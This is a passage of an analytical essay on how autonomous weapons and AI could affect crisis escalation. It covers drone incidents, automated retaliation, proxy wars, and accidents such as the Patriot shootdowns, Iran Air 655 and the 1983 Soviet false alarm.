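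For armed forces, the most worrying part of the NSA's advice concerns firmware signatures, which let a device check that an update to its built-in software comes from the manufacturer. An enemy that could forge one might install its own software on a drone or a radar. The NSA warned that the algorithms behind these signatures can be difficult or impossible to update once equipment is in service, so some hardware may need replacing. Signed messages between drones, which keep impostors out of a swarm, could have the same problem. Neither the agencies nor the companies have said that the new weaknesses make such forgery possible, or that they affect any weapon.

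According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages that they cannot yet read, to decrypt once they are able to. A government could therefore lose secrets it sent years ago, and might find out only when a rival acted on them.

The outcome might have been much worse if a hostile state had found the weaknesses first, since it would presumably have said nothing. Instead, the companies that found them told their government and gave defenders time. But two laboratories reached their results separately, within months of each other, which makes it more likely that others can do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI noted that American laboratories were not the only ones, and both are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027.

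### The case for fewer surprises

Sceptics argue that rivals notice most innovations early and find ways to counter them. Langan Riekhof and Lin think a technology is less likely to surprise anyone simply by emerging now, because researchers share so much. CNAS (2020) advised the Pentagon to expect military technologies to advance incrementally, and argued that technology "alone rarely conveys a decisive advantage". An army also needs the right organisation, training and ideas about how to fight, which take time to develop, often in view of foreign observers.

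The cryptography case partly supports them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had shown in July that an AI model could find new attacks on encryption, including one that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. That month, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this because the world was already changing its algorithms. Anyone who followed the subject had several months' notice that something like the December announcement might come, and the replacement standards were ready.

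However, a known threat can still take years to counter. In June 2026 a presidential order gave US agencies until 2035 to finish the change, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Roadside bombs are hundreds of years old, but they still shaped the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan while the American military developed expensive defences against them. Warnings may also fail to persuade the people who receive them. American analysts saw signs of a Communist build-up before the 1968 Tet offensive in Vietnam, but did not expect a major attack during the holiday.

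The historical record probably also makes the sceptics' argument look stronger than it is, because a capability that stayed secret and went unused would not appear in it. Their argument is much more convincing for missiles, aircraft and satellites, which take years to build and test, than for a software update, which needs no new factory and may need no visible test.

A countermeasure also has to arrive in time. If a government needs three months to adapt its jammers to a rival's updated drones, the rival's advantage is brief for an arms race, but it could continue throughout a confrontation as short as the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days.

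## Why might a government use such systems to start a crisis on purpose?

A government that expects its rival to catch up in three months has a reason to act before then. It might start a crisis to gain a strip of territory, a concession, or proof that the rival will back down, while hoping to keep the crisis small and avoid a war. Autonomous systems could make starting such a crisis more tempting in several ways, but each depends on conditions that may not hold.

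### Nobody on board

An attacker who sends machines puts none of its own crews at risk. Economists speak of moral hazard when people take bigger risks because they won't bear the consequences themselves. The essay on The Forge applies the idea to three encounters:

- In February 2018 an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, Israel struck air defences and military positions near Damascus, and the exchange ended only after Russia intervened.
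- In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump ordered a strike in return, cancelled it less than an hour beforehand, and chose cyber-attacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries instead.
- In 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea while trying to dump fuel on its sensors.

Iran risked its own drone in 2018. Iranian forces in 2019 and Russian forces in 2023 took risks with American drones, presumably expecting the United States to care less about losing a machine than losing a crew.

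The essay treats all three cases as evidence that drones drive escalation, but it infers commanders' thinking from their actions. The details also fit a more reassuring reading, in which losing a drone is less likely to cause escalation than losing a crewed aircraft. The 2018 exchange widened after Israel lost a crewed aircraft. Trump cancelled the 2019 strike because of worries about escalation and proportionality, and cancelling it would have been much harder if Americans had died.

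*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, by Nathan Leys, describes five invented crises, one of which shows both effects. An American F-35 fighter and four autonomous escorts fly through an air defence zone that China has declared over disputed islands. A Chinese drone comes so close that one escort classifies it as a danger to the F-35 and rams it. Each government accuses the other of recklessness and sends more uncrewed patrols.

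Leys thinks both sides would be less likely to escalate after the loss of a machine than after the death of a pilot. He compares the American outcry when Iran detained ten sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December. But leaders might send machines where they would not have sent pilots, so he expects such crises to become "more likely but less dangerous".

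Whether the total risk rises depends on the size of each effect. If uncrewed patrols quadruple the number of incidents and each incident is half as likely to escalate, the risk doubles. If each is a tenth as likely to escalate, the risk falls by 60 per cent.

### Low cost and the first move

Altmann and Sauer add two more incentives, the low cost of small drones and the difficulty of stopping a swarm. They accept that neither is radically new by itself, and that governments don't necessarily use a weapon more because it is cheap. For example, armies at peace rarely fire rifles across borders, even though ammunition is cheap. Low cost makes an attack more likely only if expense was holding the government back, and fear of the enemy's response is usually a bigger deterrent. Cheap drones probably matter more for long campaigns of harassment, which an attacker could afford even if the defenders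 shot down most of the drones.

A swarm can arrive from many directions at once. Each small drone could carry only a few hundred grams, but that could be enough to damage an antenna or kill a political leader. Altmann and Sauer think these features, together with the absence of a crew, create a strong incentive to attack first. Johnson (2020), in *AI, Drone Swarming, and Escalation Risks in Future Warfare*, likewise expects more situations in which nuclear-armed rivals feel they must use their weapons or lose them.

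The advantage of striking first depends heavily on whether the enemy's drones are scattered or kept together. Suppose each drone can attack once and has a 60 per cent chance of destroying its target. Destroying 100 scattered enemy drones would take about 167 drones, so the attacker would lose drones faster than the enemy. But if those 100 drones are all aboard one ship that a single hit would sink, five attackers have a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all. Missiles with several warheads caused a similar worry during the Cold War, because one missile could destroy several enemy missiles.

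The temptation to strike is therefore greatest early in a crisis, before the enemy has dispersed its drones.

### Attacks that may go unanswered

A government might also attack because it expects no response. In his 1966 chapter *The Art of Commitment*, the American strategist Thomas Schelling compared this to a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Governments test each other's commitments the same way. They fly over a border, claim it was an accident if anyone objects, and go further if nobody does.

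A government can more believably blame a malfunction when the weapon is autonomous, because software does malfunction and outsiders can rarely inspect it. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish military jet carrying prominent politicians. Russia says the targeting system may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check whether this is true. Turkey asks its NATO ally, the United States, to take military action.

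Leys suggests that Washington could accept the Russian explanation, true or not, because it provides a reason not to fight: "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." This could well prevent an immediate war. But if governments routinely accept the excuse, an attacker can rely on it when planning an attack. Leys also recognises that leaders might blame the weapon's owner anyway and retaliate to protect their credibility.

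Blaming a malfunction becomes less believable with each incident. A victim might think a first incident is equally likely to be a fault or an attack. If each further incident is five times as likely under a deliberate campaign as under accidental faults, the victim should be 83 per cent sure of intent after the second incident and 96 per cent after the third. Deniability is therefore much more useful to a government that wants one small gain than to one planning a series of them.

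Schelling thought that a state could discourage such probes by occasionally reacting where it didn't need to. It could also announce that it will hold owners responsible for whatever their machines do. Owners could then no longer excuse a probe as a malfunction, but this would also remove a way of calming things down after a real malfunction.

### A threat that its maker cannot withdraw

Deniability requires some doubt about what a government intended. Automated retaliation serves the opposite purpose, because it tells a rival exactly what will happen.

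Schelling argued that one way for a government to make a rival believe a threat that would hurt them both is to give up its own ability to back down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. He borrowed a legal term, the "last clear chance", for the last point at which one party can still prevent a collision. A government that commits itself first leaves this chance, and the decision to fight, to its rival. The 7,000 American troops in West Berlin, for example, could not have defeated the Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it almost impossible for Washington to stay out of a war.

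Governments tried to make it impossible for themselves to back down long before they had suitable computers. A Swiss order of April 1940 told every soldier that the country would fight if attacked and that any claim otherwise, whatever its source, was enemy propaganda, but soldiers could still have decided not to fight. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) argues that a threat of automated nuclear launch could be more credible because a computer doesn't take the harm of nuclear war into account unless someone programs it to.

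Three studies, one of British members of parliament and two of the British public, tested whether automating a nuclear threat makes it more credible and effective. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help in certain ways. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and more effective than vague ones. All three studies found some evidence that automating the threat helped further, but the results were inconsistent. Automation also made members of the public, though not the politicians, think accidental nuclear use more likely. Compared with vague threats, automated ones increased public support for military spending, which Russia would presumably not want.

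The scenario shows how automated retaliation could help an aggressor, although a survey can't show how a cabinet would react in a real crisis. A government could seize territory and then automate its defence. For example, it might occupy a disputed reef overnight and surround it with autonomous weapons that fire at any armed ship, leaving its rival with the last clear chance to avoid a war.

This works much less well for forcing a rival to leave territory it already holds. Schelling called such pressure "compellence". A trip-wire is triggered when the enemy advances, but to make the enemy retreat, a government usually has to start inflicting harm and keep doing so.

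Leys describes how automation might change an existing trip-wire, the American troops on the Korean border. In his scenario, a report to Congress recommends replacing them with robots, and politicians of both parties agree. South Korea then doubts that the United States would fight for it, because no American would die in the first attack. To make its commitment credible again, the United States could program the robots to strike North Korean targets once enough North Korean troops had crossed the border. The robots would also have to cut off contact with American commanders then, or South Korea would expect the United States to call them off. A computer glitch or a large military exercise could therefore start a war. If American soldiers were still on the border, a president would be under great pressure to fight but would still have to make the decision.

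### Two red lines on one river

Two hypothetical governments, A and B, face each other across a river, and B wants a village on A's side. B values taking the village at 10 if A does nothing and at −40 if A retaliates. A raid is worthwhile if B thinks the chance of retaliation is below 20 per cent. B expects A's leaders to hesitate and puts the chance at 10 per cent, so a raid has an expected value of 5.

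A then installs rockets that fire at B's nearest base if 50 armed soldiers cross the river, and says so publicly. B now puts the chance of retaliation at 95 per cent, which lowers the value of a raid to −37.5, so the threat deters B from raiding. But B worries about the rockets and announces its own threat, an automatic barrage on A's launchers if they fire across the river.

One night a flood traps 60 of B's soldiers, who escape in boats to A's side. The rockets fire, and so does the barrage. Both governments may learn within minutes that the soldiers were only fleeing the flood, but by then people are dead on both sides. This exchange can happen without a malfunction, and unlike the unintended feedback described earlier, it follows from rules that both governments published.

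A could have kept a way to override its rockets, but if B knew about it, B would expect A's leaders to use it and would take the threat much less seriously. A secret override would preserve the threat only until A first used it.

Even without floods, A may gain little from automation. Suppose a raid does A 10 units of harm on average when its leaders decide how to respond, and a border war does it 100. Automation cuts the yearly chance of a raid from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, but any raid now leads to war. Each automatic system also has a 0.5 per cent chance a year of starting a war by mistake.

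| Arrangement | A's expected yearly loss from raids | Loss from mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders decide on both sides | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A automates | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A and B automate | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A government gains by automating, but loses the whole gain when its rival does the same. If a crisis makes mistakes more common, the government ends up worse off than before it automated.

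Schelling thought that such a threat was sane only if the other side understood the consequences and could control itself. B understood A's red line but could not control 60 soldiers in a flood. Decentralised forces make such control harder, because a government may not know that one of its own units is about to cross a red line.

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, point out that automated self-defence could in effect let a machine start a war, and that talks on regulating military AI have mostly ignored this. They also find very little interest in automating the decision to use nuclear weapons, although it could in principle strengthen deterrence by making retaliation more certain. At a 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States pledged to keep humans in control. With nuclear weapons, leaders therefore seem to value being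 able to back down more than the theory of commitment would suggest.

### Proxies and their patrons

A government can also create a crisis through a proxy (an armed group or smaller state that fights with its support). *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines how proxy wars could draw in the great powers. Its model of direct escalation multiplies four quantities: how often smaller conflicts occur, how often great powers back opposing sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often attempts to defuse that pressure fail.

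Suppose, using invented numbers, that great powers back opposing sides in 20 per cent of smaller conflicts, that this creates serious pressure in 10 per cent of those cases, and that diplomacy then fails 5 per cent of the time. The chance that a given conflict leads to a great-power war is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. If diplomacy fails 10 per cent of the time, the risk doubles, even though diplomats still succeed in nine cases out of ten. The risk would also double if great powers backed opposing sides in twice as many conflicts.

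Kempkey and colleagues think AI could affect several of these quantities. AI makes support for a proxy cheaper and easier to deny, which could tempt more patrons to get involved. A proxy's autonomous weapon might attack a great power's forces by mistake, and fabricated information could make it harder for the patrons to work out what happened.

A client state can also deliberately draw its patron into a conflict. Schelling described how Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, moved many of his best troops to the island of Quemoy, where evacuation under fire would have been extremely difficult. If the Communists attacked, his troops would have to fight and the United States would probably have to help. An ally could do something similar, without risking an army, by placing an automated battery on a disputed coast. Kempkey and colleagues consider the South China Sea the most acute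 current case, because a clash between Chinese and Philippine vessels could bring in the United States through its defence treaty with the Philippines.

Proxies can also keep their patrons from fighting each other directly. Russia used them in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022 to pursue its aims without directly confronting NATO, and tensions rose much further when it invaded openly. None of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this partly to crisis communications and to decisions that took hours, both of which AI might undermine. They conclude that AI-enabled proxy conflict is "somewhat likely" to raise the risk of great-power war, though perhaps only slightly.

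The Cold War record is less reassuring than it sounds. If there were 40 such wars and none escalated, that would still be statistically compatible with a risk of escalation of about 7 per cent in each. The count also leaves out Korea, where Chinese and American armies fought each other, because China was not a superpower.

### Provocation by a third party

A third party may want two rivals to fight. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a state or group could hack automated nuclear systems to start a war between its enemies. Triggering a border system might be easier, because the third party could deceive its sensors without breaking into its software.

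A third government, C, could send decoy boats across the river at night with heaters and radio transmitters that imitate B's soldiers. A's rockets would fire at B, and B's barrage would follow. A would have sensor records of an apparent invasion, while B would know that none of its troops had crossed and conclude that A had attacked without provocation, so the two governments would give conflicting accounts in good faith.

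This is possible because the red lines are public. A has to tell B what will trigger its rockets, or the threat can't deter anyone, but C then also learns what to imitate. A could keep the details of its sensors secret and require several kinds of sensor to detect a crossing before the rockets fire, which would make deception harder without weakening the threat. Requiring an officer to confirm the crossing would be safer still, but it would bring back the hesitation that A wanted to remove.

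C would take a considerable risk, since A and B might discover the deception and both turn against C. C could also try to fool human commanders, but they could wait, ask the other side what happened, and consider who stood to gain.

### What autonomy adds, and what still restrains leaders

Remotely piloted drones had already created some of these incentives. Leys notes that such drones, like stealth bombers, let the United States retaliate at little risk to its own people, so autonomy is probably not a separate reason to escalate.

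| Incentive | With remotely piloted drones | What autonomy adds |
|---|---|---|
| No crew at risk | Already present | Very little |
| Low cost | Already present for small drones | Fewer operators for each drone |
| Advantage of striking first | Limited by pilots and radio links | Larger swarms that can attack in radio silence |
| Deniability | The owner can blame a pilot or a lost signal | The owner can blame the software's choice of target |
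| Automatic retaliation | A pilot still has to act | The response needs no further decision |
| Provocation by a third party | The deception has to fool a person | The deception may only have to fool sensors |

The moral hazard argument therefore applies better to drones in general than to autonomous ones. The case against autonomy rests more on the risks of large swarms and automatic responses.

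The risk of retaliation still discourages a government from starting a crisis this way. Some war games suggest that the victim may feel less pressure to retaliate for the loss of an uncrewed system than for the loss of a crew, but this applies only when the attack kills nobody. An uncrewed strike that sinks a ship with 300 sailors aboard creates as much pressure to retaliate as a crewed one.

Leaders also remain answerable for what their weapons do. Leys cites a 2015 study by James Igoe Walsh, which found that people held civilian and military leaders no less responsible for bad outcomes when autonomous weapons were used. Fear of blame probably restrains autocrats less, because the public has fewer ways to punish them. But autocrats must also consider how the victim will respond, since it could retaliate against targets with people in them.

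## What do past accidents with automated weapons and warning systems show?

The victim's response matters just as much when an attack is accidental. Automated air defences have killed allies and civilians by mistake, and a Soviet warning system once gave a false report of a nuclear attack. None of these errors led to a war, but how reassuring that is depends on what prevented one.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

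The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. A person must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the Patriot battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The software's criteria for such missiles were so broad that the descending Tornado met them, because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's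 crew sent the coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their self-defence rules allowed. If they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the battery's crew recognise the aircraft as friendly.

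Two days later a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile that destroyed the battery, as *Machine Failing* recounts. Nobody was hurt. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Critics of automation fear a larger exchange of this kind, though this one was between allies and a person fired the shot.

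Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that after the first shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The second shootdown began on 2 April when the screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode the first launcher to become ready fired. Its interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and seems to have found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

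The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. They may all have been looking at the results of one fault, because Patriot radars could create false tracks when they stood close together and followed the same aircraft. A supervisor who sees a swarm's averaged estimates can likewise mistake a shared error for independent confirmation.

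Britain and the United States were allies, and the British inquiry praised the US Army for sharing its evidence. Even so, the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* lists a 12-month delay in publishing the findings, partly because American technical data was hard to get in a format that British systems could use. Two rivals in a crisis would have much less time and little reason to share such data.

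### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Its Aegis combat system could track many targets at once and automate much of the process leading up to a shot. According to *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), the ship had entered Iranian waters against standing orders. During the fight, an Airbus airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield also used by Iranian fighters.

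Aegis accurately recorded that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. But an operator also picked up a military code, probably from a fighter on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. A sailor checked the flight schedule and missed the flight, partly because it had left 27 minutes late. Several of the ship's crew then came to believe that the airliner was descending towards them. The captain, William Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). After ten radio warnings went unanswered, he fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on the airliner.

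The network may have contributed to the belief that the aircraft was descending. Vincennes had been tracking the airliner as number 4474. According to Cox, the computer then matched the airliner with a track from another American ship, the frigate Sides, renumbered it 4131, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards a distant carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he received correct information about the jet instead of the airliner. This account is plausible but not certain. Someone may instead have misread the falling distance to the airliner as a falling altitude.

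A better display might have prevented either mistake. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, had argued strongly for an indicator of how fast a target's altitude was changing. Without one, operators had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change themselves during combat. After the shootdown, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking into a display that would show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

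The commander of the Sides, David Carlson, had correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. It was climbing gradually, emitted no fighter radar signals and did not react when he aimed his missile radar at it. But he assumed that Vincennes, which had better radar, knew more than he did, so he did not pass on his assessment. It would have been more useful than any of the data that the link between the ships carried automatically.

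Iranian commanders ordered the speedboats to break off and search for survivors. The first American explanation was badly wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had said the aircraft was diving outside its usual air corridor, but the inquiry found that it had been climbing inside the corridor. He also said that Vincennes had been in international waters, which he later admitted was incorrect. His review of the investigation still placed the main responsibility on Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Iran accused the United States of shooting the airliner down deliberately, while Washington offered to compensate the families. The two governments settled in 1996.

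A government may give a false account of an accident because its own information is wrong. Its rival then has good reason to doubt the corrected account, which can raise the risk of escalation.

### The Soviet warning of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had orders to report an attack to his superiors. He reported a malfunction instead (Scharre, 2016, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*). Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the false alarm.

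Petrov thought that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the satellite system, and the more reliable ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. He had to decide within minutes, but could be sure he was right only after about 23 minutes, when the missiles should have landed.

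It is probably too simple to call Petrov the man who saved the world, as popular accounts often do. He had no authority to launch anything. Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), a blog post that draws on his recollections, reports that the system had already alerted the general staff automatically because the warning involved five missiles. If so, senior officers received the same false alarm directly from the system and did not start a war. Scharre accepts that nobody knows what they would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack. But the risk was serious, because some Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, was cover for a surprise attack.

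The false alarm caused no dispute between the two governments because neither acted on it. Moscow could have used the hotline to ask Washington whether it had launched, but Scharre points out that the answer would have been nearly worthless, because a government that had launched a surprise attack would also deny it.

These cases don't support a general preference for people or machines. The Patriot and the Soviet satellites were wrong, while Aegis was right but its crew misread the situation. Petrov had an idea of what a real attack would look like, and he could check a second kind of sensor. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, and its training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

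Their work also made it hard to stay alert. An American general described it to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Automation bias adds to the problem.

### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that technologies with two properties will produce serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. The first is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. The second is *tight coupling*, which means that one failure quickly causes the next, with little opportunity to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

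His standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which began with a leaking seal. Within 13 seconds, several automatic safeguards had started and the operators had responded, but two valves were in the wrong position and the control panel did not show this. The operators took eight minutes to find the first and two hours and 20 minutes to find the second.

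Perrow also argued that it is hard to organise control of a system that is both tightly coupled and complex. Such a system needs central control because tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, but it also needs local discretion because only the people closest to it may understand what is going wrong.

Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" are more optimistic. They point to aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and air traffic control, which have good safety records despite using hazardous and complex equipment. These organisations look for small errors before they grow, learn from failures and defer to the person with the most relevant expertise, even if junior. The researchers' answer to Perrow's dilemma is that authority can move up or down as the situation requires.

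The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory well. False tracks, automatic mode and an ambiguous order combined within moments, and the standby rule, which was meant to prevent accidents, helped to cause this one. The response ran into Perrow's dilemma. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that this process was often too slow against ballistic missiles, but luckily no more came.

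The Tornado shootdown seems much less inevitable. The Defense Science Board found that the identification system had performed poorly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Testers had also found that Patriots could misclassify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles, but operators' training did not cover this. Hawley had warned about relying on automation in air defence in an unpublished 1992 paper. A specialist who investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

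On the high-reliability view, the Army should have acted on these warnings. Instead, after the 1991 Gulf War, it gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot units were still not high-reliability organisations. Training by then included false alarms, but crews still moved to other jobs before they became expert, and similar errors still occurred in tests.

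An air-defence unit probably could not match the record of a well-run carrier deck. Many of the military operations that these researchers studied took place outside combat, where safety did not have to compete with other aims. A Patriot crew that holds fire too long can also get people killed. In 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Saudi Arabia. The US Navy, whose carriers are a favourite example of high reliability, still makes air-defence errors. In December 2024 one of its cruisers shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in an apparent case of friendly fire, though both crew members ejected safely (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*).

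The development process that *Machine Failing* criticises is partly to blame. The American military usually fixed its requirements first and let operators try the product near the end, when major changes were too expensive. The 1991 failure came from a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Earlier contact with the crews might have corrected that assumption. This explanation is convincing for several failures, but it is less useful for interactions that neither engineers nor operators could foresee.

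Hawley combines the two older theories. He calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents but also thinks that better training and a warier attitude would make them rarer. This seems right, since Perrow accepted that more effort would reduce failures. Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable over a long enough period is hard to test because it specifies no period. A government deciding whether to field a weapon needs to know whether to expect a false attack every year or every 500 years.

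### One error, many shots

In his 2016 study, Scharre focuses more on how much harm a weapon can do before someone corrects it than on how often it fails. He compares weapons that attack radars, including two hypothetical drones, in a scenario where they all have the same flaw and mistake friendly radars for enemy ones.

| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Time in the air | Wrong targets it could attack |
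|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | The operator | About 4½ minutes | One |
| Harpy, a loitering weapon | The weapon, within a set area | Over 2½ hours | One |
| Drone that asks for approval | The operator, for each shot | Many hours | Probably one or a few before the operator notices |
| Drone that needs no approval | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles for |

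The Harpy is riskier than the HARM, even if their warheads are the same size, because it has more time and space in which to find a wrong target. The autonomous drone is riskier still because it can repeat the mistake. If 50 such drones share the same software and carry four missiles each, the same error could lead to 200 wrong attacks before anyone intervened. Even if such a failure were a tenth as likely as a single wrong shot by a supervised weapon, the expected number of wrong attacks would be 20 times as high.

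Scharre argues that people are safer in this respect because they differ. One soldier may make a terrible mistake, but thousands are very unlikely to make the same one at the same time. The Patriot record weakens this argument somewhat, because operators in three places all misjudged the F/A-18 after training that taught them to trust the same software. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

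His argument that people can stop an accident from happening again is stronger. Commanders had about ten days between the two shootdowns to change the procedures. Their first change did not prevent the second shootdown, but the Air Force then stopped the batteries from firing on their own authority. An autonomous fleet out of contact could not have received such an order.

### Why did none of these errors cause a war?

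The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that wars begin by accident. He argues that European governments in July 1914 understood that mobilisation would mean war and went ahead anyway, although the crisis is usually cited as a case of mobilisation plans forcing countries into a war that nobody wanted. On this view, an accident may give leaders an occasion for war, but they still have to decide to fight.

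Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) supports part of this argument. Reiter found only three wars between states since 1816 that began because one side expected an imminent attack: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. This suggests that the fear of being struck first rarely starts a war by itself. But the First World War killed millions of people, so the risk still matters. Andrew Szarejko's *Do Accidental Wars Happen?* (2021) looks beyond wars between states to America's wars with Native American peoples, which such lists usually leave out.

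These accidents fit Trachtenberg's view, but they are an easy test for it. Britain was not going to attack the United States over the loss of a Tornado. Iran was much weaker than the United States and exhausted by eight years of war with Iraq, and a ceasefire began within seven weeks of the shootdown. Only the 1983 alarm involved two nuclear rivals who seriously feared each other, and it killed nobody. None of the cases shows what happens when a machine kills many people on one side of a confrontation that both governments already expect to end in war.

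Critics of autonomous weapons correctly reply that people had time to absorb these errors. But time after a shot can only help contain the consequences, while time before it can prevent the shot. The Patriot crew had about a minute and Rogers less than five, and both fired at the wrong aircraft. Petrov had more time to check his alarm, and nobody fired. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they are consistent with the idea that short deadlines make false reports more likely to cause deaths.

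The time available afterwards kept the shootdowns from escalating. No British or Iranian system was set to return fire automatically when the missiles hit. Iranian officers could send their speedboats to look for survivors, and both governments had weeks to decide what the event meant. If an automated coastal battery had fired at Vincennes in response to the attack on Flight 655, American commanders would have faced a real attack on their ship before anyone had established that the aircraft was an airliner. Leaders could still have stopped there, as Trachtenberg would expect, but more people would have died and they would have had a stronger reason to continue fighting.

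### What near misses can tell us about the odds

It is hard to estimate the risk of war from the number of near misses, since even the rate of Patriot errors depends on what one counts. Two of the system's 11 engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft, which is 18 per cent. Measured against the 41,000 coalition flights, the two shootdowns give a rate of about 1 in 20,000. The Defense Science Board thought that 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the rate lower than one in a million. The first rate is the most relevant for deciding whether to trust a Patriot that is about to fire, and the last for estimating how often errors will occur in a larger force.

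Studies of accidents usually select cases that ended in an accident. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence operators, examines Flight 655 and the Patriot shootdowns alongside the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. Such cases help show how these systems fail, but they can't show how often, because they leave out the occasions when a crew correctly held fire and nobody wrote a report.

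Secrecy makes the count of false alarms too low. Governments have reasons to hide them, and an incident that one officer quietly dismissed may leave no record. Suppose historians know of 20 serious false alarms, none of which led to war. That record would be statistically compatible with a risk of war of up to about 14 per cent for each alarm. If archives revealed another 180 that also ended peacefully, the limit would fall to 1.5 per cent, but there would also have been ten times as many chances for a war to start. In both cases, the record would be compatible with an expected total of up to about three wars over the whole period. We therefore learn more from additional near misses about how well people handled each alarm than about the overall danger.

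Nuclear false alarms are also hard to learn from because a nuclear war could have left few people to study them. Suppose each alarm has either a 0.1 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. The world would get through 20 alarms without war about 98 per cent of the time in the first case and 36 per cent in the second, so a record without nuclear war seems to favour the lower figure. But if nuclear war would have killed all historians, any historian who examines the record will find no nuclear war, whichever figure is right. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. The problem matters much less for the Vincennes, because many historians would have survived a war between the United States and Iran.

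## What have war games and simulations found?

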